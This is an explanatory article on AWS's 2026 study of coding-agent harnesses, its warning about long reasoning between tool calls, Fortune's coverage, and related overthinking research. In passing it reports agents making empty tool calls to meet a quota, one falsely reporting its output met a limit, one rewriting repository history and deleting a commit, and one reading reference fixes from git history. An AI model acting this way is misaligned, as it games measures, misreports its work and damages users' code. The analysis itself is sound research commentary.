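# The June 2026 AWS paper on AI agents that reason themselves off task

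## What AWS published in June 2026 and how a coding agent works

On 8 June 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released research on AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, generating some reasoning, calling a software tool and receiving the result, until it stops. The agents that AWS studied work on computer code, mostly by fixing bugs. The research deals chiefly with the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls and reports the results back to it, and with how much of a model's ability a badly designed harness can waste. In a short passage on a different point, the researchers warn that a model that reasons for too long before using its tools starts to rely on assumptions about the files and programs it is working on and may skip the checks that would correct them. The business magazine *Fortune* put that warning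 in the summary line of its report.

### The blog post and the paper

Amazon Science first described the work in a blog post, *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*. Much of the post explains how file-editing tools go wrong and how Simple Strands Agent (SSA), an open-source harness from AWS, avoids those errors. Five paragraphs discuss the balance between reasoning and tool use. The rest covers which tools suit different companies' models, SSA's scores on three benchmarks, and the server settings that can affect such scores.

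Eight days later, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) set out the research in full on the preprint server arXiv. Its authors are Gaurav Gupta, Vatshank Chaturvedi, Sudipta Sengupta, Jun Huan and Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for agentic AI at AWS. They use the name "intent-execution gap" for mismatches, in both directions, between what a model intends and what its harness does. They report SSA's scores with models from several companies, then analyse the steps agents took to reach their solutions, which the blog post doesn't cover. The paper is more than 100 pages long, and nearly all of it is appendices.

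The post's line about a paper "we just published" was added later. Northwest Quantum Nexus, a regional quantum-computing collaborative, had a copy of the post on its site by 11 June, titled *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*. The copy has the same passage on reasoning, word for word, but doesn't mention a paper. So as far as the public could see, the "paper" in *Fortune*'s summary line of 8 June was the blog post.

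Gupta and colleagues submitted the paper on 16 June, replaced it with a second version the next day and posted a third on 1 October. The June abstract gave a total of 138,000 trajectories, or full records of individual agent runs, on three benchmarks. Twenty-one models making five attempts at each of the benchmarks' 1,320 tasks would produce 138,600, so the total probably counts every run in the study. The October version has about 154,000 trajectories from 38 models and adds a fourth benchmark, Deep-SWE. The original 21 models include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table of Deep-SWE results lists 17 newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Figures from Gupta and colleagues come from the October version unless a date indicates otherwise.

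### One bug fix, step by step

The simplest example in the paper is a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy lets users combine mathematical models, and one function returns a table showing which outputs of the combination depend on which inputs. The table was wrong for some nested combinations because a line in separable.py filled a block of it with the number 1 instead of copying in values the program had already computed. The reference fix changes only that line.

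An agent working on this bug consists of a model and a harness. The model can only generate text. The harness is an ordinary program that sends text to the model, reads what comes back and acts on it. The files, programs and services that the harness can reach on the model's behalf make up the environment: here, a copy of Astropy's code, a Python interpreter and a command line. A run goes roughly like this:

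1. The harness turns the bug report into a prompt, adds standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model.
2. The model generates reasoning, which is text for its own use about what to do next (researchers also call this chain of thought). It then generates a tool call, a structured request such as a shell command that searches the code for the name of the faulty function.
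3. The harness runs that command in the environment and appends the output to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the lengthened conversation back to the model, which generates more reasoning and another tool call. Over the following rounds the calls might open separable.py, run a short script that reproduces the error, replace the faulty line and run the script again.
5. The model calls a tool that submits the work, and the loop ends. The harness then extracts the difference between the original files and the edited ones, which programmers call a patch.

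In the run that Gupta and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 left the code unchanged for about the first half, then fixed the problem with a single edit.

The model never has direct access to the files. It works from the conversation, which contains only what earlier tool calls returned. If no call has opened a file, anything the model generates about that file's contents is inference from other evidence or from its training.

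The design goes back to *ReAct* (2022), in which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed that a model should alternate between reasoning and acting. Earlier methods had used only one or the other. They enlarged the agent's set of possible actions, *A*, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A step from *A*, such as running a command, can change the environment or return information about it, while a step from *L* only adds a thought to the conversation. The basic loop has no fixed amount of reasoning between steps from *A*, and the warning about long reasoning concerns that freedom.

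To score a run on a bug like this one, the benchmark's software applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs tests that the agent has not seen. If the tests pass, the run counts as resolved. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, and for this reason Gupta and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task. Their main measure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. They define it through a general formula for *k* attempts, averaged over all tasks:

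pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts at a task, *c* is the number that passed, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* items out of *a*. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, so a model that fixes a bug in three of five attempts scores 0.6 on that task. Its pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts drawn from the five succeeds, is 0.9. Neither number measures how the agent got to its patch. An agent that finds the fix at once gets the same credit as one that finds it, deletes it and writes it again. This limitation led Gupta and colleagues to study the trajectories themselves.

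### The harness AWS built

SSA is a deliberately plain version of this loop, with one model and no second agent to plan or review. Amazon Science compares a harness to an operating system around the model, and SSA's parts fit the comparison fairly well. Adapters translate between each model company's interface and a common format, so the same loop can run Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok or Qwen models. A conversation manager shortens long outputs and trims old turns when the conversation gets too long for the model. Small control programs called hooks discard malformed tool calls, stop runs that exceed set limits and record everything for later analysis.

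Strands Agents' *Benchmark Harnesses*, AWS's documentation for the code, lists a small set of tools: a command line, a file editor, a "think" tool and a "submit" tool. Some details vary with the model. For example, the GPT models edit files through a patch format that OpenAI documents, and the prompt for Claude models includes a reasoning nudge, an instruction to check things with tools instead of reasoning further. The core loop is the same for all of them, but comparing two model families in this study also means, to a small degree, comparing two sets of prompts and tools.

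All the experiments ran in Docker containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and software. A command that deletes the wrong directory therefore damages the container, not the researcher's machine. Strands Agents advises anyone who runs the code to use a container too, and to keep passwords, access keys and production data out of the agent's reach.

### The four benchmarks

SWE-Bench-Verified, the oldest of the four, has 500 tasks, each a real bug report or feature request. The SWE-bench project, which maintains it, and OpenAI selected the tasks from a larger collection after human reviewers checked that the descriptions were clear and the tests correct. The tasks come from just 12 Python repositories, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark and reports in *Why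 we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks, a sign that those tasks were in the models' training data.

Deng and Da (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder. It has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories. Many of the problems require changes across several files and could take a professional hours or days. AWS used the 731 public problems. Terminal-Bench-2 has 89 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, security and other fields, which an agent carries out at a command line under fixed limits on time, memory and processing power.

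Deep-SWE, the October addition, comes from the company Datacurve and has 113 long tasks across 91 repositories in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public repositories. Epoch AI notes that this limits the chance that a model has seen the answers in training. A handwritten program grades each solution by what the code does, so an unusual fix can still pass.

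Each of these benchmarks gives the agent a bounded technical task and checks the result automatically. None of them has the agent work in a company's live systems or handle email, purchases or customer records.

### What *Fortune* added

Lichtenberg (2026) covered the research in the *Fortune* article *'We may be flying blind'*, published on the day of the blog post, and interviewed Deoras for it. Parts of the article follow the published work closely, such as the finding that server settings alone can move a benchmark score by 5 to 10 percentage points. Its best-known phrases follow that work less closely.

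According to the article's summary line, "unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble". The word "unsupervised" does not appear in the blog post. The agents in the experiments worked without human help, as any agent does on these benchmarks, and AWS did not compare them with agents supervised by a person. The research is therefore no evidence that supervision would have prevented the trouble.

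The headline describes agents as "straying off task". Amazon Science does write that a model may drift "away from the original goal", but it is discussing faulty file edits, whose unwanted results clutter the conversation and later mislead the model. The passage on reasoning describes a narrower harm, in which the agent makes tool calls based on wrong assumptions or skips checks it should have made. Such an agent may still be working on its assigned task, but doing it badly.

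Lichtenberg also writes, "The longer the chain of thought, the further the drift," but the blog post doesn't measure reasoning length against error. It contains only the claim that a model can spend "too long" reasoning. In the paper, the warning takes up part of one short section and appears in neither the abstract nor the conclusion. The design principles emphasized at the end concern precise edits, clear reports of what each edit changed, and faithful transmission of tool output.

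The remaining material comes from Deoras, an author of the paper. His remarks are good evidence of what the team believes, but they go beyond what the team tested. He said "we may be flying blind" in answer to a question about companies that deploy agents without proper guardrails, not about the length of a model's reasoning. He also proposed the remedy that *Fortune* reported, a sandbox in which agents can try out actions before they touch production systems. The blog post doesn't propose this. It describes using containers to run the experiments safely and changing the wording of the prompt to address excessive reasoning.

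## How too much reasoning separates an agent from its environment

In Section 2.2 of the paper, Gupta and colleagues warn that a model that reasons for a long time without calling a tool can come to rely on unchecked assumptions about its environment. It then makes tool calls based on those assumptions or skips a check that would have exposed a wrong one. Amazon Science adds that such assumptions can seem coherent with the rest of the reasoning and still not match the actual state of the system.

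Neither text explains why longer reasoning should lead a model to make assumptions, but the design of the loop suggests a reason. The model receives nothing new from the environment while it reasons. Its guesses go into the same text as its observations, so its later reasoning can build on a guess as if it were an observation.

An agent working on the Astropy bug might write a long analysis from the bug report alone, before opening any file. If it guesses wrong about how a line reads, its edit fails at once with an error message, because SSA's file editor replaces a passage only if the model's version of the old text matches lines in the file. A wrong guess about how the code behaves can go unnoticed much longer. If the analysis wrongly assumes that a function fills the empty part of a table with zeros, the model can write an edit that the editor accepts, and only running the code will reveal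 the error. An agent that also skips the run will submit a broken patch. Skipped checks are harder to find in a trajectory than failed calls, which leave error messages.

Too little reasoning also causes problems. Gupta and colleagues describe the resulting tool use as reactive, with shallow exploration, redundant calls and steps in a poor order. The agent receives accurate information but doesn't use it well. It might, for example, open files in the order a directory listing gives them, read one of them twice, and run the full test suite before it knows which part of the code matters.

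SSA includes a remedy for this opposite failure. Two older Qwen models cannot generate reasoning between tool calls, so they get a "think" tool, which only records the text the model passes to it. According to the tool's description, the model should write three to five short bullet points at certain moments, such as after locating a bug and before editing. The accompanying prompt instructs the model to list three to five possible causes before exploring anything, which means reasoning without evidence. This differs from the failure in the warning because the model has to present its guesses as hypotheses, and later steps in the prompt require it to run code.

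The warning against too much reasoning is best read as a claim about how long an agent reasons without a new tool result, more than about how much it reasons in total. An agent that generates 50,000 words of reasoning across a hundred tool calls may stay closer to the facts than one that generates 5,000 words before its first call.

### Ten unchecked assumptions

A small calculation shows how unchecked assumptions could add up. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that each assumption is right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that the agent's next action works only if all *n* assumptions are right. Then:

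P(all *n* right) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 10, all ten assumptions hold only about 60% of the time. With twenty assumptions, that falls to about 36%. If the agent uses a tool to check its assumptions after every five and corrects any that are wrong, it never depends on more than five unchecked assumptions at once, and all five hold about 77% of the time.

This is roughly the picture behind Lichtenberg's line about longer reasoning and further drift. Real reasoning need not follow it, because a model can reread its own text, find two conflicting statements and drop one. If it corrects half of its errors this way, *p* rises to 0.975 and all ten assumptions hold about 78% of the time.

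Errors also tend to share causes. A model that assumes the wrong version of a library will be wrong about many of its functions, and when errors cluster like this, more runs have none. In the extreme case, where the ten assumptions are either all right or all wrong, they are all right 95% of the time. Many wrong assumptions never affect an action, and long reasoning may contain few assumptions about the environment. For example, a model can write thousands of words comparing two ways to fix a function it has already read.

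The calculation can also underestimate the decline. If reasoning becomes less reliable the further it gets from the last observation, *p* falls as *n* grows. Gupta and colleagues measured neither quantity. The arithmetic is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show how often the mechanism causes a failure.

### The reasoning nudge

AWS uses the reasoning nudge, which is only a line in some of the prompts, to encourage the model to reason just enough to choose its next action and then prioritize gathering evidence. SSA doesn't cut reasoning short or force a tool call.

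Gupta and colleagues found that giving Claude models a target number of tool uses helped. Their prompt for these models includes the sentence "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times." They write that the exact number is unimportant and is meant to push the model toward action.

The AWS researchers trace this style of prompt to Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-Bench-Verified and disclosed a "minor prompt addition" containing the same sentence. A second sentence told the model to write its own tests before attempting the problem. SSA's Claude prompt includes both sentences. The model had a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Anthropic didn't present the addition as a cure for excessive reasoning, an explanation that comes from AWS.

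An equally good explanation is that telling an agent to make a hundred tool calls and write tests first may lead it to test its work more. That could raise scores even if the model reasoned for as long as before.

Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty tool calls until they reached the target number. An empty call returns no information about the environment, so an agent can meet its quota without checking anything. Amazon Science attributes the behaviour to a literal reading of the instruction. For these two families, AWS removed the number and kept the general advice to use tools as much as possible, which it says achieved the same balance.

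The episode shows that the number of tool calls is a poor measure of how well an agent tracks its environment. To be useful, a call has to return accurate information that could prove an assumption wrong. A harness that returns false or incomplete results can mislead even an agent that checks everything.

### Why batching commands had mixed results

The same trade-off appeared when AWS tried to save time on Terminal-Bench-2. Most tool calls on that benchmark are shell commands, and each one normally takes a full round of the loop. A batch tool lets the model send several commands in one call. The harness runs them in order, in the same shell, and returns the results together.

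Batching commands saves rounds, but it also delays feedback. Suppose a model has to install a library, run a script that needs it and then inspect the script's output file. If it sends one command at a time, it can see that the installation failed before it starts the script. With a batch, it has to write all three commands in advance and predict how each will change the system. SSA's batch tool continues after an error unless the model sets it to stop, so the second and third commands will run even if the first one fails. Batching doesn't add this risk when the commands don't depend on each other, such as when reading three files, and SSA's instructions for Terminal-Bench-2 mostly recommend it for cases like that.

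According to Gupta and colleagues, Claude models responded to batching by reasoning more, and spent the time they saved on rounds working out what the terminal's state would be. Gemini and Grok models didn't reason more, so they still saved time. The researchers see the extra reasoning as another form of the failure from Section 2.2, and conclude that the right balance between reasoning and interaction depends on the model family.

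That comparison goes a little too far. The problem Amazon Science describes for Claude is time, because the extra reasoning used up about as much time as the batching had saved, on a benchmark with strict time limits. Running out of time is different from acting on a false assumption, and the researchers give no evidence that Claude's batched commands were wrong more often.

The paper doesn't give separate scores for each model family with and without batching. The main text lists batching among the factors that each move Terminal-Bench-2 scores by 5 to 10 points, but the appendix on the subject gives that figure only for removing time and memory limits. The list of tools assigns the batch tools to Gemini and GPT models, while Grok, which supposedly benefited from batching, has a tool that runs one command at a time.

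### What the prompts and settings show

The nudge is meant to correct excessive reasoning, but the paper doesn't compare scores with and without it or relate the length of a model's reasoning to failure. The phrase "we found that" suggests the team tried several versions of the prompts, but readers can't tell how many runs they did or how large the effect was.

Gupta and colleagues had much of the data they needed to check whether tool calls fail more often after long reasoning. SSA records the number of reasoning tokens in each round, and they had Claude Opus 4.6 label every tool call, partly to separate real errors, such as a request for a file that doesn't exist, from harmless ones. The closest the paper comes to this check is a set of charts of total output tokens against pass@1, with one point for each model. Those totals mix reasoning with everything else a model generates, and comparing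 models can't isolate the effect of reasoning within any one of them.

The appendices show that most of the experiments ran without the nudges that Section 2.2 describes. The table below matches the printed prompts to the configurations for the five main model families. "Permission" marks a weaker wording, which says that the model can make as many tool calls as it likes. The researchers seem to count this as a nudge too, since they recommend a Qwen prompt containing it to anyone who wants to include a nudge.

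| Model family | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro | Terminal-Bench-2 | Deep-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Target of 100 calls (none for Sonnet 4.0) | None | Permission | Permission |
| Gemini | None | None | None | Permission |
| Grok | "As much as possible" | None | Permission | Permission |
| GPT | Permission | Permission | Permission | Permission |
| Qwen | None or permission | None | Permission (target of 100 calls for Qwen3.6) | Permission |

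The numerical target appears in only seven of the study's 80 configurations, for five Claude models on one benchmark and two Qwen models on another. One configuration, for Grok, uses the qualitative wording without a number. Section 2.2 lists Gemini as a family that did well with the qualitative wording, but the Gemini prompts for the three original benchmarks contain no nudge.

The Gemini models did well without a nudge. On SWE-Bench-Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro without one and Claude Opus 4.6 with the target of 100 calls both resolved 80.8% of runs, though these are different models and either might have scored higher or lower under another prompt. On Terminal-Bench-2, Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain over a published score, 16 points, also without a nudge. SSA's strong results are not evidence that the nudge works, because many of them came without it.

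The prompts also encourage long reasoning. All 13 that the paper prints, including the Claude prompt with the target of 100 calls, tell the model that its thinking should be thorough and that it's "fine if it's very long". Most of the frontier models also ran at high or maximum effort, a setting that controls how much work a model puts into its response. Opus 4.6 ran at "max", GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "high". AWS took these settings from the model companies' documentation where it could, which makes sense for a study that tries to reproduce published scores. But they're an awkward basis for a claim about excessive reasoning, because the main results include no matching runs in which the same models reasoned less.

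These settings don't directly contradict the warning, because a prompt can allow a lot of thinking and still ask the model to spread it over many tool calls. Several of the Claude models also ran in a mode that lets them think between calls. But the settings do rule out reading the warning as a claim that more reasoning is always worse. The team evidently didn't believe that, or it would have turned the effort down.

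### Runs with thinking turned off

One result in the appendices looks like direct evidence for the warning. With thinking disabled, so that it didn't generate a separate block of reasoning before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 64.7% of its Terminal-Bench-2 runs, compared with a published score of 59.1%.

But the published run had no thinking either. Anthropic states in its system card for Sonnet 4.6, which reports the model's tests, that it obtained the 59.1% with "no thinking budget". (A summary table in the card labels the score "default thinking", but the benchmark section and its chart both describe a run without thinking.) The two runs therefore differ in harness (SSA versus Terminus-2, which Anthropic used), prompts and computing infrastructure, but not in whether the model used thinking.

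Chance may also have contributed to the difference. SSA's score has a 95% confidence interval of ±4.4 points, and the published score comes from the same number of runs, 445, so it should be about as uncertain. Treating all the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 6.4 points for the difference, more than the 5.6 points observed.

The other Claude models on Terminal-Bench-2 don't suggest that turning thinking off was an advantage. These are their scores under the benchmark's standard limits:

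| Model | Thinking in AWS's runs | SSA score (%) | Published score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Adaptive, maximum effort | 73.9 | 65.4 | +8.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | On, budget of 128,000 tokens | 65.4 | 59.8 | +5.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 64.7 | 59.1 | +5.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | On, budget of 200,000 tokens | 49.2 | 51.0 | −1.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | On, budget of 128,000 tokens | 41.6 | 41.0 | +0.6 |

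Opus 4.6 gained the most, with thinking at maximum effort. Opus 4.5 with thinking gained as much as Sonnet 4.6 without it. Turning thinking off doesn't necessarily stop a model from reasoning, because it can still write out a plan in its ordinary output before it calls a tool.

A closer comparison would keep the model and harness the same and change only the thinking. The *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has a few such pairs, all run in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.4% without thinking and 53.9% with it, a difference equal to four of the benchmark's 89 tasks. With thinking, DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 34.8% to 36.0% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 18.0% to 24.7%.

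Even the Opus result has more than one explanation. Vals AI ran the benchmark with a time limit, and thinking takes time, so the model may have run out of time on some tasks. The token counts slightly favour AWS's account. Opus 4.5 used about 1.05 million tokens per task without thinking and 712,000 with it. Since a harness resends the whole conversation to the model in every round, the higher total could mean that the model did more rounds of tool use when it wasn't thinking. Vals AI doesn't list the number of tool calls, though, so this remains a guess.

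The Sonnet 4.6 system card also compares high and maximum effort, again with mixed results. On MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use over many steps, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse at finding the causes of software failures (26.4% against 27.9%) but better at financial research (63.3% against 61.4%) and in a simulated vending-machine business, where it ended with $7,204 instead of $6,625. An effort setting may also change how many tool calls a model makes, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reasoning. They're consistent with a balance that varies by task, and they give little support to a general rule that longer reasoning makes agents worse.

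The same document contains the nearest thing to the missing test of the nudge. Anthropic found that a longer prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's score on SWE-Bench-Verified from 79.6% to 80.2%. The added text included the sentence about using tools more than 100 times, but it also told the model to write tests first, look for root causes and reason thoroughly. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of more tool use from that of more careful reasoning. The gain was three tasks in 500, which doesn't show a large effect from the nudge on this model.

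### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The missing experiment isn't hard to design. According to Strands Agents, users can override every SSA setting from the command line, so outsiders with access to the models could run the experiment too.

A first version would use one model and one set of tasks and change a single sentence of the prompt. Some runs would have no nudge, some would have the qualitative wording, and some would have the target of 100 calls. The instruction to write tests first would have to be in every prompt or in none, since it could raise scores by itself. Other runs could include a sentence that asks for care without mentioning tools, to show whether any extra encouragement has the same effect. The researchers would also need to lift the time limits, or they would mistake slow reasoning for bad reasoning.

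The final score alone wouldn't be enough to test AWS's explanation, which predicts a sequence of changes. With the nudge, the model should reason for less time between tool results, make fewer calls based on false assumptions, submit fewer untested patches, and resolve more tasks as a result. If scores rose but the model still reasoned for as long between tool results, the nudge would be working in some other way, probably through additional testing.

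The experiment would need many runs. Five attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified would give a margin of error of about 2.2 points for the difference between two prompts, if every run counts as independent. On the same assumption, detecting a gain as small as Anthropic's 0.6 points would take roughly 34,000 runs per prompt. Comparing the prompts task by task would reduce that number, because many tasks are so easy or so hard that the prompt makes no difference.

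Changing the prompt would test the remedy, but testing the mechanism requires controlling how long the model reasons. Existing trajectories aren't enough, however many there are, because hard tasks probably cause both long reasoning and failure. The two would therefore occur together even if reasoning did no harm. Outside studies of overthinking in agents face the same problem.

Researchers could get around this problem by branching a run partway through. They would stop the agent and copy both the conversation and the container, so that every copy starts from the same state. In some copies the model would have to call a tool immediately. In others it could first reason for another 1,000 or 10,000 tokens. Only the amount of reasoning before the next observation would differ. If the warning is right, the copies with more reasoning should make more calls based on false assumptions, and fewer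 of them should end in a correct patch. The comparison would also show whether a moderate amount of reasoning works better than an immediate tool call, as AWS's account of the opposite failure implies.

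## What other studies find about long reasoning and agent failure

Other researchers have tested the link between long reasoning and failure more directly than AWS did. Their results differ depending on what they compared. Long reasoning tends to go with failure in comparisons across tasks or models. But when researchers vary the amount of reasoning on the same task, more reasoning usually helps or makes little difference, except on some puzzles designed to mislead the model.

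### Hard tasks cause both long reasoning and failure

Hard tasks tend to cause both long reasoning and failure, so a correlation between the two can be misleading. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks, using 2,000 tokens of reasoning on each, and 30% of hard tasks, using 10,000 tokens on each. The long runs succeed far less often than the short ones. But if the model would have solved only 20% of the hard tasks with 2,000 tokens, the longer reasoning helped despite the correlation.

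Differences between models cause a similar problem, because a weak model may produce both rambling reasoning and bad patches. Comparing several attempts by one model at one task removes both problems, but luck can still affect the results. An agent that happens to open the wrong file first may reason at length about why nothing works and then fail, in which case the trouble caused the long reasoning. To rule this out, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves.

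Even then, the setting has to change what the model does. In the robotics experiments of *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a thinking budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. It rarely came near either limit, so its median use per turn was similar, at 420 tokens under the larger budget and 387 under the smaller one. The tasks also have to leave room for improvement. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) includes a trial of Opus 5 at five effort levels on two programming tasks. The model got full marks on both at every level, so the trial couldn't have shown that more effort improves accuracy.

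### Overthinking in software agents

The study closest to the AWS warning, *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), came out sixteen months earlier. It defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. Cuadron, Li and colleagues ran 19 models on SWE-Bench-Verified and had Claude Sonnet 3.5 score 3,908 trajectories from 0 to 10, without telling it which runs had succeeded. The scoring was based on three patterns: continuing to plan without acting, issuing several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, and stopping work because of an untested prediction. Four human experts scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

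Models with higher average overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Each extra point on the score went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models, which companies train to generate long reasoning before they answer, and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. But this comparison can't show that overthinking caused the failures, because small models tended to score higher and are worse at fixing bugs for many other reasons. The score also counts giving up early, which ruins a run however long the agent has reasoned.

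Cuadron and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 and found less overthinking at high effort than at low effort. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs and had an average overthinking score of 2.43, compared with 21.0% and 2.77 at low effort. They describe the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by only 14%. The score evidently doesn't measure how much a model reasons. OpenAI also hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could score those runs only on what the agent did.

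Their most useful result comes from repeated attempts at the same bugs. The researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept whichever attempt had the lower overthinking score. This raised the success rate to 27.3%, and choosing among three attempts raised it to 30.3%. If the score were unrelated to success, the rate would have stayed near 21%. Task difficulty can't explain the gain, because each choice was between attempts at the same bug. An agent might still overthink because its attempt has already gone wrong, but the selection method works even if that is the case. Two low-effort attempts cost $800 over the whole benchmark, compared with $1,400 for one high-effort attempt.

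Changing the interface made a bigger difference than changing the reasoning effort. When o1 at high effort could call tools through a native format instead of writing its actions as text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains such a large jump, because it raised o1's score on a separate tool-use test only from 36% to 41%.

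### Less consistent doesn't mean less accurate

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer models reason and act, the more "incoherent" their failures become. It's easy to take this to mean that long reasoning causes more errors, but incoherence measures something else. The researchers have a model attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

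error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that the model repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes between them. Incoherence is variance divided by total error.

Two hypothetical agents each attempt ten bugs many times, with one test per bug. The first always fixes the same five bugs and never fixes the others, while the second fixes each bug in half of its attempts. Both succeed in 50% of their runs, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5. Many users would prefer the second agent because they could run it again if it failed.

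Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on tasks including graduate-level science questions and SWE-bench bugs. When they sorted the questions by average reasoning length, incoherence rose with length. They acknowledge that this also selects for difficulty, so they compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, but about as accurate as the shorter ones. They split the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions instead, so that result is more about long runs than long reasoning.

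They also raised the reasoning budgets on the science questions. Accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger budgets therefore generally made the models slightly more consistent, even though attempts that happened to run long were less consistent. One would expect this if long reasoning is partly a symptom of an attempt that is already going wrong.

### Puzzles on which longer reasoning does harm

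*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of harm, using tasks designed so that longer reasoning would lower accuracy. One type of prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question of this type correctly. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90%, and to about 80% when the distraction was Python code instead of probabilities.

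The researchers set the budgets and kept the questions the same, so difficulty can't be the cause. But they set the budgets partly through phrases such as "think harder", which might affect a model in other ways. To check this, they also sampled five answers per question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. Opus 4's accuracy again declined as its answers got longer. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with the Python distractions it did better at higher budgets.

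In another of their tasks, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, and hours of study were the best guide. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few other students with their real grades largely corrected this. The result resembles the AWS paper's warning about unchecked assumptions, in that plausible assumptions replaced better ones until the model had some evidence. But the evidence came in the prompt, and the model had no tools to look for it.

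None of these tasks involves an agent, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they had to design new tasks. Their experiments are good evidence that longer reasoning can cause errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does so in ordinary work.

### Turning up the effort on newer agents

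Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran a much more current test. They varied the effort settings of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. Two of their four benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, involve agents.

Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort. But on Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed, so its total dropped from 76 to 73 out of 89.

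This is probably due to chance rather than damage from too much reasoning. Each model made only one attempt per task at each level, so chance alone could reverse a result. A fair coin tossed 13 times will split at least as unevenly as 8 to 5 more than half the time. When Sun and colleagues made four runs on another coding benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

A more serious problem for the AWS paper's explanation is that agents usually checked their work more at high effort. If long reasoning took the place of checking, they should have checked less. Sun and colleagues found this by having Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models verified their work more often at the highest effort than at the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved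 at both effort levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) similarly reports that, at higher effort, agents could devote less of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from information they already had and more to retrieving, interpreting and verifying information. The pattern varied a lot between tasks.

Extra checking doesn't guarantee a better result. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the grading program's check for that limit. On another, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort than in its successful run at lower effort, but it also rewrote a repository's history and removed a commit it should have kept.

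Some of the benefit of high effort may also come from looking up answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment included the repository's history, which could contain the reference fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Reading the history counts as consulting the environment, but it doesn't show that the model is better at solving problems.

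Higher effort also lengthened the runs. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of long reasoning between two tool results either.

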